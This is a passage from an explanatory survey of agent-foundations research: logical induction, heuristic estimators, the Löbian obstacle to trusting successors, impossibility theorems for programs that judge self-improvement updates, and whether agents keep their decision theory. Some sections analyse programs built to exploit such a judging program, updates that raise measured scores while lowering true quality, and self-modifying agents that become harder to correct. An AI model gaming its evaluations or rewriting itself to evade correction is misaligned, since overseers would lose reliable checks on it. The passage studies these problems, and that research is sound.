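Before anyone had proved Fermat's last theorem, a mathematician could sensibly say that if it were false, certain elliptic curves would lack a property called modularity. Now that the theorem has been proved, ordinary logic also lets us infer "1 = 2" from its being false, but the claim about elliptic curves still seems a better answer to what would follow if it were.

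A logical inductor can estimate how likely φ would be if ψ were true by dividing the price of "φ and ψ" by the price of ψ. As long as ψ is consistent with the theory, these conditional prices themselves form a logical inductor for the theory with ψ added as an axiom. But once the prover has refuted ψ, ψ is false in every world consistent with what has been proved so far. There is then no way to value a trader's position given ψ, so the logical induction criterion allows any conditional prices. An agent faces this problem when it has proved that it will reject an option and asks what would have happened if it had taken it. One proposal for completing functional decision theory therefore uses the inductor's prices from before the proof was found. The criterion doesn't guarantee that those prices are sensible either, because it allows a reasoner to be wrong for any finite length of time.

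The problem of old evidence is how a theory can gain support from facts that were known before anyone proposed it. Astronomers rightly counted Mercury's orbit in favour of general relativity, although they had long known that the orbit did not fit Newton's theory. A perfect Bayesian never faces this problem because it has already used all its evidence to assess every possible theory, but a reasoner with limited time can think of a theory after seeing the facts that support it. Philosophers have suggested that solving the problem of logical omniscience would help, but nobody has shown that logical inductors give old evidence the right weight.

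### Heuristic arguments

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) of the Alignment Research Center start instead from the way mathematicians make rough estimates. They seek a heuristic estimator, a procedure that takes a mathematical quantity and some informal arguments about it and returns an estimate. Its basic principle is to treat two quantities as independent unless there is an argument that they are not.

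Any probability estimate for a mathematical claim is provisional, because a further argument can overturn it. For example, about 1 in 13.8 numbers near a million is prime. If we treat the primality of n and of n + 2 as independent, the chance that both are prime is about 1 in 191. But n and n + 2 are either both odd or both even, which doubles the estimate to about 1 in 95. Accounting for divisibility by 3 lowers it to about 1 in 127, and similar corrections for larger primes bring it to about 1 in 145. For n and n + 1, assuming independence also gives 1 in 191, but one of the two numbers is always even, so the right answer is zero.

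A logical inductor gives more weight to a pattern because it has worked before. A heuristic estimator would use the structure of the problem, without needing a long record of similar cases. Christiano and colleagues distinguish this approach from running experiments or sampling at random, and discuss possible uses in machine learning. The difference would matter most for rare failures. If an AI system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure. An argument based on how the system works might still give a useful estimate of how often it fails.

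Christiano and colleagues present this as an open problem. They mainly ask whether any estimator can accept the arguments mathematicians find convincing without also accepting spurious ones, and they describe a simple attempt that proved inadequate. The problem resembles the earlier difficulty with selected proofs, because someone who chooses which arguments to supply may be able to push an estimate in the direction they want.

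*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) develops a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. In the example of the primes, if an estimator can predict that the argument about divisibility by 3 will lower its estimate, it should lower the estimate already. The logical induction criterion implies that logical inductors have a similar property in the long run. For heuristic estimators, the requirement is so far a condition that a successful definition should satisfy, and it would have to hold for the current estimate rather than after an unknown number of days.

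## Can an agent trust a successor that reasons as it does?

A logical inductor comes to trust its own later probabilities, but an agent that builds a successor or rewrites its own code has to trust what another program will do. By Demski's definition, one agent trusts another if it would rather leave the other's decisions alone when given the chance to change them. The definition covers an AI system and its next version, people who rely on an AI system, and an AI system that lets people correct it.

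### Predicting a smarter successor

An agent could check a successor by working out what it would do in every situation and approving it only if every action were acceptable. This fails if the successor is smarter. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not predict its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as it did. As the article *Vingean reflection* explains, they could still study how the program searched through possible lines of play. That gave them good reason to believe it was trying to win.

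Vingean reflection means reasoning about a mind, especially one like one's own, in general terms, without predicting its exact choices. It is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued that people cannot foresee what minds much smarter than theirs would do. In January 2015 MIRI released a report on the subject by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. They wanted self-improving agents to reason reliably about their future versions, because those versions may far surpass human intelligence.

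Formal work on this question restricts what an agent may use in its proofs about a successor. The agent may prove that any action its successor takes is safe, but the proof may not rely on a list of those actions. Reflective oracles avoid the difficulty of reasoning without such a list, but only by letting the agent look up what its successor will do.

### The Löbian obstacle

In a 2013 draft on tiling agents, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed what goes wrong when such an agent relies on proof. Suppose the agent reasons in a formal system T and takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule in the same system. It would like to argue as follows:

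1. The successor takes an action b only if T proves that b is safe.
2. If T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.
3. Therefore, any action the successor takes is safe.

The agent can establish line 1 by reading the successor's code. Line 2 has the form □P → P, where P is "b is safe". By Löb's theorem, T proves line 2 for a particular action only if T also proves that the action is safe. The agent needs line 2 for every action the successor might consider, including dangerous ones. If T proved line 2 for all of them, it would also prove that all of them are safe. The agent could instead try to prove the safety of each action the successor will take, but it would have to know those actions in advance. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

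The agent can use line 2 if its successor reasons in a weaker system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic plus a description of the world. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, and let T₂ be T₁ plus the same principle about T₁. Löb's theorem does not forbid this, because each system includes the principle only for systems below it.

| Generation | Acts on proofs in | Can approve a successor that uses |
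|---|---|---|
| First | T₂ | T₁ or T₀ |
| Second | T₁ | T₀ |
| Third | T₀ | Neither T₀ nor anything stronger |

The third agent can still act, but it cannot approve a successor that acts on proofs in its own system. A designer who started with T₁₀₀₀ would get a thousand successors before the chain ended. Each step down loses little proving power in practice, since ordinary arithmetic already proves nearly everything an engineer would want to use. But the designer fixes the number of generations at the start, and every generation must reason in a weaker system than its parent, which is an odd restriction on a machine meant to improve itself.

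### Putting a task off forever

Letting the agent use line 2 freely might remove the obstacle, but it can lead to what Fallenstein and Soares (2014) call the procrastination paradox in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*.

Suppose an agent must ensure that someone eventually presses a button. Each day it can press the button or leave the job to the next day's version of itself. It leaves the job whenever it can prove that the button will still get pressed. Today's version reasons that tomorrow's will either press the button or leave it after proving that someone will press it later. If whatever tomorrow's version proves is true, the button gets pressed in both cases, so today's version can wait. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

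The agent has proved something false, so Löb's theorem rules out a kind of trust that would have been a mistake. The descending chain avoids this mistake. The T₂ agent may leave pressing the button to the T₁ agent, which may leave it to the T₀ agent. The T₀ agent cannot rely on a successor, so it presses the button.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft includes a partial solution by Fallenstein in which every generation uses the same system. The system has an extra symbol, κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number, and it replaces line 2 with a weaker rule:

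If κ > 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true.

Suppose the goal is to avoid disaster for the next κ steps. The parent proves that its own next step is safe. Its successor will act only if it proves that its actions avoid disaster for κ steps, and the rule lets the parent conclude from this that they avoid disaster for at least κ − 1. Adding the parent's own step gives κ safe steps. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Since κ could be any whole number, the argument covers any finite number of steps.

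This solution works well for goals that consist of avoiding something, but it makes the agent with the button too hasty. That agent would have to prove that the button will be pressed within κ steps for every value of κ, including 0, so it could never wait, even with a good reason to. Designers would also have to define the agent's goal in terms of a number that corresponds to nothing in the world.

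### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

A different approach replaces proof with probability. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a result by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, and called it a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truths. They showed that coherent probabilities can describe themselves almost exactly. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

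if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1

A reasoner with these probabilities is certain of any true statement that places one of its probabilities strictly between two fractions, but it may be wrong about the exact value. Consider the sentence G, "the probability of G is less than 1". If P(G) were 0.9, the reasoner would be certain that P(G) is between 0.8 and 0.95, and therefore certain of G, which would make P(G) 1, not 0.9. The same argument rules out every other value below 1, so P(G) is 1. This makes G false, even though the reasoner is certain of it. But the reasoner is also certain that P(G) is above 0.999, and above any other fraction less than 1, so its error about P(G) is smaller than any positive fraction.

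That small inexactness is a minor drawback, and accepting it avoids the paradoxes of self-reference. Christiano and his coauthors proved that such probabilities exist, but no program can compute them, because they are coherent, and this is a more serious drawback. Logical inductors are computable and achieve a similar kind of self-trust, though only in the long run.

Such a reasoner is also limited in what it can believe about itself. The rule above describes P from the outside. A post on the Alignment Forum, *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, adds an inner version, stated in the reasoner's own language. A reasoner that obeys the outer rule can be certain that it is coherent, but it must assign probability 0 to the claim that it is coherent and also obeys the inner version. It would presumably have the same problem with an identical successor,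 so an agent could have a good property that it could never attribute to a copy of itself.

### Logics without introspection

Philosophers and computer scientists usually model knowledge and belief with logics that assume the agent knows what it knows. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, argues that most of these logics break down if the agent can also consider sentences about its own knowledge. Write Kφ for "the agent knows φ". The standard assumptions are that the agent knows every theorem of the logic, draws the consequences of what it knows, and has positive introspection, which means that if it knows φ, it knows that it knows φ. With self-referential sentences, these assumptions yield a version of Löb's theorem:

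K(Kφ → φ) → Kφ

Most logics of knowledge also assume that whatever the agent knows is true (Kφ → φ). The agent knows this principle because it is part of the logic. By Löb's theorem, the agent therefore knows every statement φ, including "1 + 1 = 3". Standard logics of belief fail in a similar way, because assuming that an agent's beliefs never contradict each other implies that it believes a contradiction.

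Ahrenbach's two replacement logics drop positive introspection. In one, an agent that believes φ must consider it possible that it knows φ. Requiring the agent to believe that it knows φ would bring back positive introspection, and with it Löb's theorem.

The new logics help less with self-improving machines than their names suggest. An agent that relies on formal proof can't avoid positive introspection, because it can check its own proof of φ and so prove that it has proved φ. Ahrenbach instead has in mind a human-like agent that deals with the outside world on incomplete evidence.

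Even that agent faces an older paradox, which Richard Montague published in 1963. Let D be the sentence "the agent does not know D". If the agent knew D, D would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know D, which is what D states. This argument proves D, and the agent knows whatever the logic proves, so it also knows D. The contradiction arises even without introspection. Ahrenbach's rules for knowledge are therefore consistent only if the agent cannot consider sentences like D, and Ahrenbach thinks this restriction is unreasonable for human-like agents. The argument does not apply to the rules for belief, because they do not assume that beliefs are true.

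### Demski's reason for changing approach

Demski lost interest in the Löbian approach because results about probabilistic agents looked strong enough and did not require its suspicious-looking devices. Demski also thinks expected utility describes agents better than a search for safety proofs does, and would rather establish safety properties of a whole system than have it prove each action safe.

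*Understanding Trust* credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. The proof of Löb's theorem repeatedly infers □B from □(A → B) and □A. This step is valid when □P means "P is provable", but it can fail when □P means "the agent gives P a probability of at least 90%". If A → B and A each have a probability of 90%, B may have a probability of only 80%.

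Armstrong did not prove that probabilistic agents would approve of their successors, and the absence of an obstacle is not by itself a reason for trust. Demski has since proved that some updateless agents would approve of their successors under strong assumptions, but presents the proofs as sketches and doesn't expect such theorems to give much practical advice for a long time. Probabilistic trust also lacks the certainty of proof, so small doubts can add up over many generations.

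### Can a program tell whether an update is an improvement?

The earlier results concern agents that justify successors by proof. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved limits on any program that judges updates, whatever method it uses. They call such a program a gate. It might be a test suite, a reward model (a network trained to score behaviour) or an automated code reviewer. A gate receives the current agent p and a proposed replacement q, and it must always stop and either accept or reject q.

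Their first theorem uses a very simple measure of quality. A program scores 1 if, on input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. An ideal gate would accept q exactly when q scores higher than p, but no such gate exists. To see why, take any gate and let p be a program that just outputs 0, so its score is 0. Let q be a program that does the following:

1. It runs the gate on p and on its own code.
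2. If the gate accepts, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects, it outputs 1.

Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can use its own code in this way. If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0, so the gate has accepted a program no better than p. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement. Every gate therefore makes at least one mistake.

The argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, as long as some programs score better than others. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem nearly restates Rice's theorem of 1953, which showed that no program can decide any nontrivial question about what other programs compute. Their proof adds an explicit example of a candidate that exploits the gate, and they provide versions of their three main theorems for the proof checker Lean.

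The second theorem also rules out a gate with the possibly easier job of finding just one improvement in a list of proposals, even if its search program can read the code of whatever generates them. The generator can put a program c first on the list and fill the rest with copies of p. The program c runs the search and outputs 0 if the search picks c, and 1 otherwise. If the search picks c, then c scores 0 and is not an improvement. If it picks nothing, it misses c, which scores 1. If it picks anything else, it has chosen a copy of p, which is no better than p.

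Randomness does not help either. Suppose a gate flips coins and gives the wrong answer with probability at most 1/3 on every input. Since it always stops, it has only finitely many sequences of coin flips on each input. A deterministic program could try them all, calculate the probability of acceptance, and accept if it is at least 1/2. That program would be a perfect gate, which the first theorem rules out. Hiding the gate's code can stop someone from writing the program that defeats it, but such a program still exists, and each accepted or rejected proposal reveals a little about how the gate works.

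Moser and colleagues argue that the theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a person, because such a gate is not a program. But if a program could in principle reproduce the reviewer's decisions, the first theorem would apply to the reviewer too. The practical case for human review is that nobody can run a copy of the reviewer to write the program that would fool them.

A gate can still guarantee that it never accepts a bad update, for example by rejecting everything. A more useful gate accepts only updates that come with a proof of improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself, works this way. Such a gate misses infinitely many real improvements, because proving that q is better than p may require proving that p never stops, and no proof system can prove every true claim of that kind.

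### Time limits and a falling true score

The impossibility no longer holds if the gate only has to evaluate what programs do within a time limit. Suppose the gate checks a fixed number of proposals, and a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps. The gate can then run every proposal for T steps and pick one that beats the current agent, if there is one. The program that outputs the opposite of the gate's prediction is no longer a counterexample. It would have to run the gate, which takes more than T steps, so it would run out of time and score 0.

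The gate is now completely reliable, but it checks the measured score rather than the true one. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise the measured score while lowering the true one. For example, a test might have six tasks with a limit of one hour each. The original agent solves all six but takes slightly more than an hour on each, so its measured score is 0. The first update solves one task immediately, solves four slowly and fails the last. Each further update solves one more task immediately and fails one more.

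| | Tasks solved within an hour (measured score) | Tasks solved eventually (true score) |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0 | 6 |
| After one update | 1 | 5 |
| After two updates | 2 | 4 |
| After three updates | 3 | 3 |

A gate that judges the measured score perfectly accepts all of these updates. None of the programs refers to the gate or tries to deceive it. For a user who needs every answer within an hour, the updates are real improvements, so the example matters only if people care about something the test leaves out. Moser and colleagues suggest periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss here but not the loss of a quality that the test doesn't measure.

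### Do these limits apply to systems that learn from tests?

The Löbian obstacle does not stop an AI system that changes itself and keeps the changes that work, because such a system compares scores and never needs the principle that whatever it proves is true. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) report in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that working self-improving systems have replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical estimates and outside benchmarks. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites the code that directs a language model and uses benchmarks to test whether a new version is better.

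According to Zhang and colleagues, language models that criticise and revise their own answers stop improving after a few rounds. Without outside feedback they often fail to correct errors in their reasoning, and revision can make their answers worse. The models may be unable to tell which answers are right, and Löb's theorem is probably not the reason they stop improving.

The 2026 theorems apply to tests because they cover every automated gate that always stops. They are worst-case results, so they rule out a gate that handles every possible program correctly, but not one that works well on the updates people actually propose. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no general method can decide whether a change is an improvement, which is also a worst-case result. The example with falling true scores is more relevant to current practice because it needs only a benchmark with a time limit and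 some updates that trade slow successes for fast ones.

The best argument that self-improving systems will eventually need something like proof comes from the number of changes they might make. If a system modifies itself a billion times and each change has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, the expected number of corruptions is about a thousand. To have a 99% chance of avoiding all of them, the system would need to keep the risk from each change to about 1 in 100 billion. Testing alone would require roughly 300 billion trials of each change without a failure to show this with 95% confidence. A proof could in principle give that much confidence, if someone could state exactly what it means for the goals to stay the same.

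Proof has also become more practical since 2013, because AI systems can now write very long proofs that a computer can check. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes requiring a system to supply a proof with each change it makes to itself, so that people can establish properties of the whole system even as its code changes. If people choose the proof checker and the system can never alter it, the system does not have to prove that the checker is reliable. The Löbian obstacle returns if the system must itself justify relying on the checker, for instance before it builds a successor that will use the same checker on proofs nobody has seen yet.

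Designers can also keep the learning algorithm fixed and let the system change only what it learns. Such a system might become very capable without having to approve a new way of reasoning. But nobody knows how to rule out that a trained network contains something like an agent, with its own reasons to modify the system.

The calculation about a billion changes assumes that a single corruption is permanent. A system that can go back to its earlier versions does not need every change to be right, so ordinary tests may be enough, except for changes that make the system unwilling to go back.

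## Would an agent keep the decision theory it starts with?

An agent that can rewrite its own code can change how it makes decisions. If the decision theory its makers chose recommends a replacement, the agent will keep the original only until it can switch. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends a replacement in some cases where the agent expects someone to predict it. Updateless decision theory (UDT) does not recommend one under strong assumptions that Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport stated exactly in 2025. A stable decision theory can make an agent with bad goals harder to correct.

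### How a causal agent rewrites itself

Suppose a CDT agent learns on Monday that a predictor will scan its code on Wednesday and offer it Newcomb's two boxes on Friday. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and the agent can rewrite itself on Tuesday. A rewrite on Tuesday would change the code the predictor scans, so its effect on the prediction counts under CDT. An agent that will take one box on Friday gets $990,000 on average, and one that will take both gets $11,000. Under CDT, becoming a one-boxer is therefore worth $979,000 to the agent.

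If the agent first hears about the game on Thursday, the scan is already over and nothing it does can change what is in the opaque box. Rewriting itself to take one box would cost it $1,000, so it stays as it is.

The replacement that looks best on Tuesday therefore takes one box if the prediction depends on the agent's code after the rewrite, and both boxes if the prediction depends only on something earlier. Suppose a second predictor, just as accurate, scanned the agent on Monday. The rewritten agent will take both of that predictor's boxes and usually find the opaque one empty. It might do the same twenty years later if someone used a saved copy of Monday's code to predict its choice. The agent's choices will keep depending on whether a prediction was based on its code from before or after the rewrite, although Tuesday matters only because the agent happened to change then.

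Evidential decision theory (EDT) has a similar problem. Finnveden argues in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* that an EDT agent would replace itself with a successor that tries to benefit whoever the original agent's choice was correlated with at the time of the change. The successor would look for more evidence about those correlations, but would not cooperate on the basis of new correlations of its own.

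Philosophers disagree about whether this counts against CDT. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* quotes Yudkowsky and Soares, who praise CDT for revealing its own flaws but doubt that a theory can be the right account of rational choice if it directs agents to abandon it as soon as possible. A causal decision theorist can answer that the agent performs two acts, rewriting itself on Tuesday and taking boxes on Friday, and that CDT judges each correctly by its effects. MacAskill's distinction between acts and character allows the same answer.

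Demski rejects this answer in *coherent care*, arguing that an agent is many decisions with a shared purpose, much as an animal's organs work together. On this view, advice that sets Tuesday's agent against Friday's treats parts of the same agent as rivals. This argument will not persuade someone who thinks each choice stands alone. A more practical concern for a designer is that an agent built to follow CDT may soon follow a different decision theory. It may also rush to commit itself before other agents do, which would start what researchers call a commitment race.

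### What updatelessness buys, and what it costs

Counterfactual mugging shows why a UDT agent has less need to bind itself. In the version that Demski uses in *in defense of open minded udt*, the predictor asks for $100 if a fair coin lands tails, and on heads pays $10,000 to an agent that would have paid on tails. Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

and refusing is worth nothing. A CDT agent that hears about the game early enough would give up to $4,950 for a way to force itself to pay on tails. A UDT agent pays anyway and needs no such device.

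The agent that sees tails bears the cost. Demski illustrates this with a predictor that returns every week with the same offer about the same toss. After 100 weeks, the agent has paid $10,000. Had the coin landed heads, it would have received $1 million, so the calculation that justified paying in the first week still justifies it, and the UDT agent pays forever. Many people who would pay once will feel foolish long before the hundredth payment.

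An agent can limit the loss by treating the two outcomes of the toss as parties to a bargain. In Demski's example, the agent starts with $500 and the predictor will come five times. The agent maximises the product of the amount it ends up with on tails and the amount it ends up with on heads, as in a standard model of bargaining.

| Payments made | Money if tails | Money if heads | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
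| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

This agent pays twice and then stops, whereas an agent that maximises its average money pays all five times and has nothing left on tails. The compromise is appealing but hard to justify in this game alone, because the agent on tails only loses by it and would have no reason to agree unless the compromise were part of a larger deal. Demski presents the game as a toy example.

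### When the coin is a mathematical fact

The predictor can replace the coin with a distant binary digit of π. It asks for $100 if the digit is 0, and if the digit is 1 it pays $10,000 to an agent that would have paid on 0. An agent that has not calculated the digit gives each value a probability of ½, so it expects a policy of paying to gain $4,950 on average, as with the coin. But if the digit is in fact 0, it could not have been 1, and an agent with a faster computer would have known this before the offer and refused to pay.

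A UDT agent's behavior here depends on how much mathematics its prior (the beliefs it starts with) already contains. *coherent care* counts this as a drawback of UDT. CDT and EDT agents choose using their current beliefs, although CDT also needs causal information. A UDT agent also needs a prior, and someone has to decide which mathematical truths that prior includes.

Including too few mathematical facts in the prior is dangerous. At these stakes, the agent pays whenever its prior gives the digit 1 a probability above 100/10,100, or about 1%. An agent that began with 2% confidence in a false mathematical claim would therefore keep paying when offered the same bet on that claim, even after disproving it. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so an agent that always deferred to them would be acting on noise. But if the prior includes everything the agent will ever work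 out, the agent refuses every offer of this kind and loses the gains updatelessness was meant to provide.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport use a coin of unknown bias to show when an agent should learn. All biases are equally likely at first, and the agent sees some practice tosses before the real one. The stakes are now $10 and $100. Suppose the first ten practice tosses all land on the side that would cost the agent $10. The chance that the next toss does the same is then 11/12.

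If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing these ten tosses, the agent should take them into account. By paying, it would expect to lose 11/12 × $10 = $9.17 and gain 1/12 × $100 = $8.33, so it refuses. In a second version, the predictor pays $100 with a probability equal to the agent's chance of paying, averaged over all the practice tosses it might have seen. The agent should then pay no matter which tosses it saw. In both versions, the agent follows UDT and gives its evidence exactly as much influence as the predictor does.

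Ideally, an agent would treat its own calculations the same way, using a result unless someone's behaviour depends on what it would have done without that result. Nobody has worked out how to specify this, because there is no list of what an agent might find by thinking, as there is of the ways ten tosses might land. In 2023, Demski and Martín Soto developed a form of UDT for logical inductors, but Demski, Hsia and Rapoport call it "not a very good one".

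Readers of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* suggested simpler rules. One proposed that agents rely on their prior about physics but learn freely about logic. Another wondered whether the agent should stop paying on the day it would have worked out the digit unaided. The second rule would at least limit the losses to the period when the agent would not have known the digit.

Ordinary facts can cause trouble too. Demski imagines a UDT agent that initially gave a 50% chance to ending up in Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to update in the usual way. After finding itself on Earth, the agent still refuses counterfactual muggings if the lizards' reward would have been large enough, even though it knows it will never meet them. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about unfamiliar worlds, and a broad prior contains many possibilities like this one. A commenter replied that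 worlds that reward a policy may balance worlds that punish it. Demski accepted that the original claim was too strong but doubted that everything would cancel.

Demski's tentative remedy lets an agent act on old beliefs for a while but eventually makes it act as if it had learned each fact. Such an agent would stop paying in the weekly game. Another commenter objected that no general rule can separate safe lessons from harmful ones, since for any single fact an agent either learns it and loses the strategic benefit or ignores it and may waste resources on a world that does not exist. That seems right for a single choice, but over many choices an agent can still decide how often to accept each kind of loss.

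### A theorem about updateless agents

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport looked for conditions under which a probabilistic agent, which does not face the Löbian obstacle, has a reason to leave itself unchanged. In their model, a self-modification forces the agent to give a particular response to a particular observation.

An agent that chooses its entire policy at once never does strictly better by rewriting itself, provided that outcomes depend only on its outward behaviour. This is easy to prove, because for every policy that includes rewriting, another produces the same behaviour without it. The proof doesn't cover an agent that makes a series of choices and has to trust its later ones.

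Their main theorem therefore concerns Dai's original version of UDT, which chooses a response to each observation separately. The theorem states that such an agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action to all the alternatives, given five assumptions:

- Fairness: rewriting itself is worth exactly as much to the agent as pretending to do so and then acting in the way the rewrite would have forced.
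- Limited changes: each rewrite changes the response to one other observation, and it cannot install a further rewrite.
- Faith in its choices: the agent expects "whatever response my calculation picks" to be worth at least as much as the best response it could name.
- Coordination: the agent is certain that the response that looks best for another observation on its own is also the best one to combine with its present choice.
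- Self-knowledge: the agent is certain that it chooses by UDT, though it need not know what it will choose.

Suppose the agent considers rewriting itself on Monday so that it will go north on Tuesday. By fairness, this is worth the same as pretending to rewrite itself on Monday and going north on Tuesday anyway, which cannot be worth more than the best combination of a Monday action and a Tuesday action. By faith, the agent can do as well as that best combination by choosing a good Monday action and leaving Tuesday's action to the calculation that finds the best combination. By coordination, the calculation the agent runs on Tuesday gives the same answer, and by self-knowledge the agent already expects to follow it. So some Monday action without a rewrite is worth at least as much as the rewrite.

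The coordination assumption excludes a known flaw in the original UDT. Someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and asks again, telling it that this is the second time. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability q to pressing green on the other occasion, the expected value is $10q for green and $5(1 − q) for red. It presses red whenever q is below ⅓, so it may get only $5. Such an agent would benefit from rewriting itself to choose whole policies.

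The assumption of faith is what most limits how well the theorem applies to real machines. A logically omniscient agent satisfies it automatically, because it knows what every calculation will return. Suppose a less capable agent has found that going north on Tuesday is worth 10 and going south is worth nothing, but is only 95% sure that Tuesday's calculation will pick north. Leaving the choice until Tuesday then has an expected value of 9.5, so the agent would rather commit now to going north. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you find it. The proof also requires the agent to assign probabilities to its own probabilities, and the known coherent way of doing this is not computable.

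Under the theorem, an agent therefore doesn't need to predict its later self's actions, but it still needs to know how good they will be, which is nearly the same requirement. Even an agent that satisfies every assumption might rewrite itself if it is indifferent between doing so and staying the same.

Finnveden's argument about EDT suggests one way that fairness can fail. A commenter on *in defense of open minded udt* asked whether a person's decision to program an AI to take some action is correlated with the same things as the AI's own decision to take it a thousand years later. The person's choice probably resembles the choices of other humans, while the AI's may resemble those of other superintelligences. If so, forcing the action now is not equivalent to choosing it later, and an agent may have good reason to force it. Demski replied that any theorem of this kind must assume that the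 world responds only to an agent's policy, not to how the agent computes it. The commenter agreed that this assumption would answer the objection but would not rely on it in practice.

According to *understanding trust project update*, Demski's follow-up paper *Communication & Trust* drops a different simplifying assumption, that self-modifications are a separate class of actions that always work. It instead assumes that every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. Demski calls the improvement incremental.

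### Where functional decision theory wants a replacement

The flaw in the two-button game also affects functional decision theory (FDT) as defined in its 2017 paper. An agent using that version considers what would happen if its procedure returned a different action on the observation it has actually made. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* gives an example in which two copies of a deterministic agent play a prisoner's dilemma, but one learns it is a guard and the other learns it is an inmate. The inmate's payoff comes first in each pair.

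| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
| Inmate defects | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

The guard considers changing what FDT returns to a guard. That change would not alter what FDT returns to an inmate, so the guard treats the inmate's action as fixed and defects, gaining 2 if the inmate cooperates and 4 if the inmate defects. The inmate reasons the same way and also defects. They end up with −1 and 0, an average of −0.5, whereas they would have averaged 3.5 if both had cooperated. An agent that knew about the game before learning its role would replace this form of FDT with one that cooperates in either role.

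Giving the two outputs a common source in the agent's graph does not help, because FDT's do operator cuts the arrows leading into the output it changes. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses a whole policy, which helps because one policy covers both roles. The example therefore refutes the simpler equation but probably not the version they prefer.

The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) tests the policy version on a larger group in *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma*. A thousand identical deterministic agents, each caring only about its own money, decide whether to pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, every agent who didn't volunteer gets $1 million, and the volunteers get nothing. If all the agents have the same observations, they all make the same choice, so none should volunteer, because each would lose $1.

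Now each agent receives a different number from 1 to 1,000. Agents that follow policy-based FDT can choose a rule such as "number 1 volunteers". Before anyone sees a number, each agent's expected payoff under this rule is almost exactly $999,000. Without numbers, even agents that could act at random would expect at most about $992,000, by each volunteering with a probability of about 0.7%. However, the agents must all choose the same one of a thousand equally good rules, and they do so only because they break ties identically. The action-based version would probably leave everyone with nothing, though loops believes this without having proved it.

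Policy-based FDT does well here, but not every agent would want to adopt it. A selfish CDT agent that already knows it is number 1, and that ties go against number 1, would lose $1 by switching to it. An agent that already follows policy-based FDT still volunteers, because it judges the policy without using its number. Similarly, in counterfactual mugging, a UDT agent still pays after seeing tails, and a CDT agent that has seen tails doesn't want to switch to UDT. Since neither agent wants to switch after the toss, stability at that point cannot show which theory is right.

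### Stable decisions and wrong goals

A CDT agent that rewrites its decision theory before Newcomb's problem keeps the same goals, but observers may find it hard to tell a new decision theory from a new goal. For example, in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a CDT agent that values its copy's payoff as much as its own cooperates, as an FDT agent would. Cooperating gives a total of 6 rather than 5 if the copy cooperates, and 5 rather than 2 if the copy defects. The CDT agent would still take both boxes from a predictor whose welfare it ignores, so caring about others does not reproduce FDT in general.

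Goals and decision theory can be even harder to separate. Finnveden describes a successor to an EDT agent that keeps trying to benefit particular agents because of a correlation its parent once had, which looks much like a new goal. Conversely, *coherent care* allows an agent to refuse counterfactual mugging because it cares only about the real world, and it does not know which world that is until it learns how the coin landed. Demski admits that this idea is unfinished, but if it works, designers must decide what an agent should care about to determine how updateless it should be.

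UDT can also stop an agent from acting on what it learns about people's values. The discussion of *in defense of open minded udt* includes an AI that thinks people are equally likely to value puppies or rainbows and will find out which before it acts. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, and the wrong choice is worth nothing.

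| Policy | Value if only the actual world counts | Value if both possible worlds count |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make what people turn out to value | 95 | 95 |
| Make the other thing | 0 | 95 |

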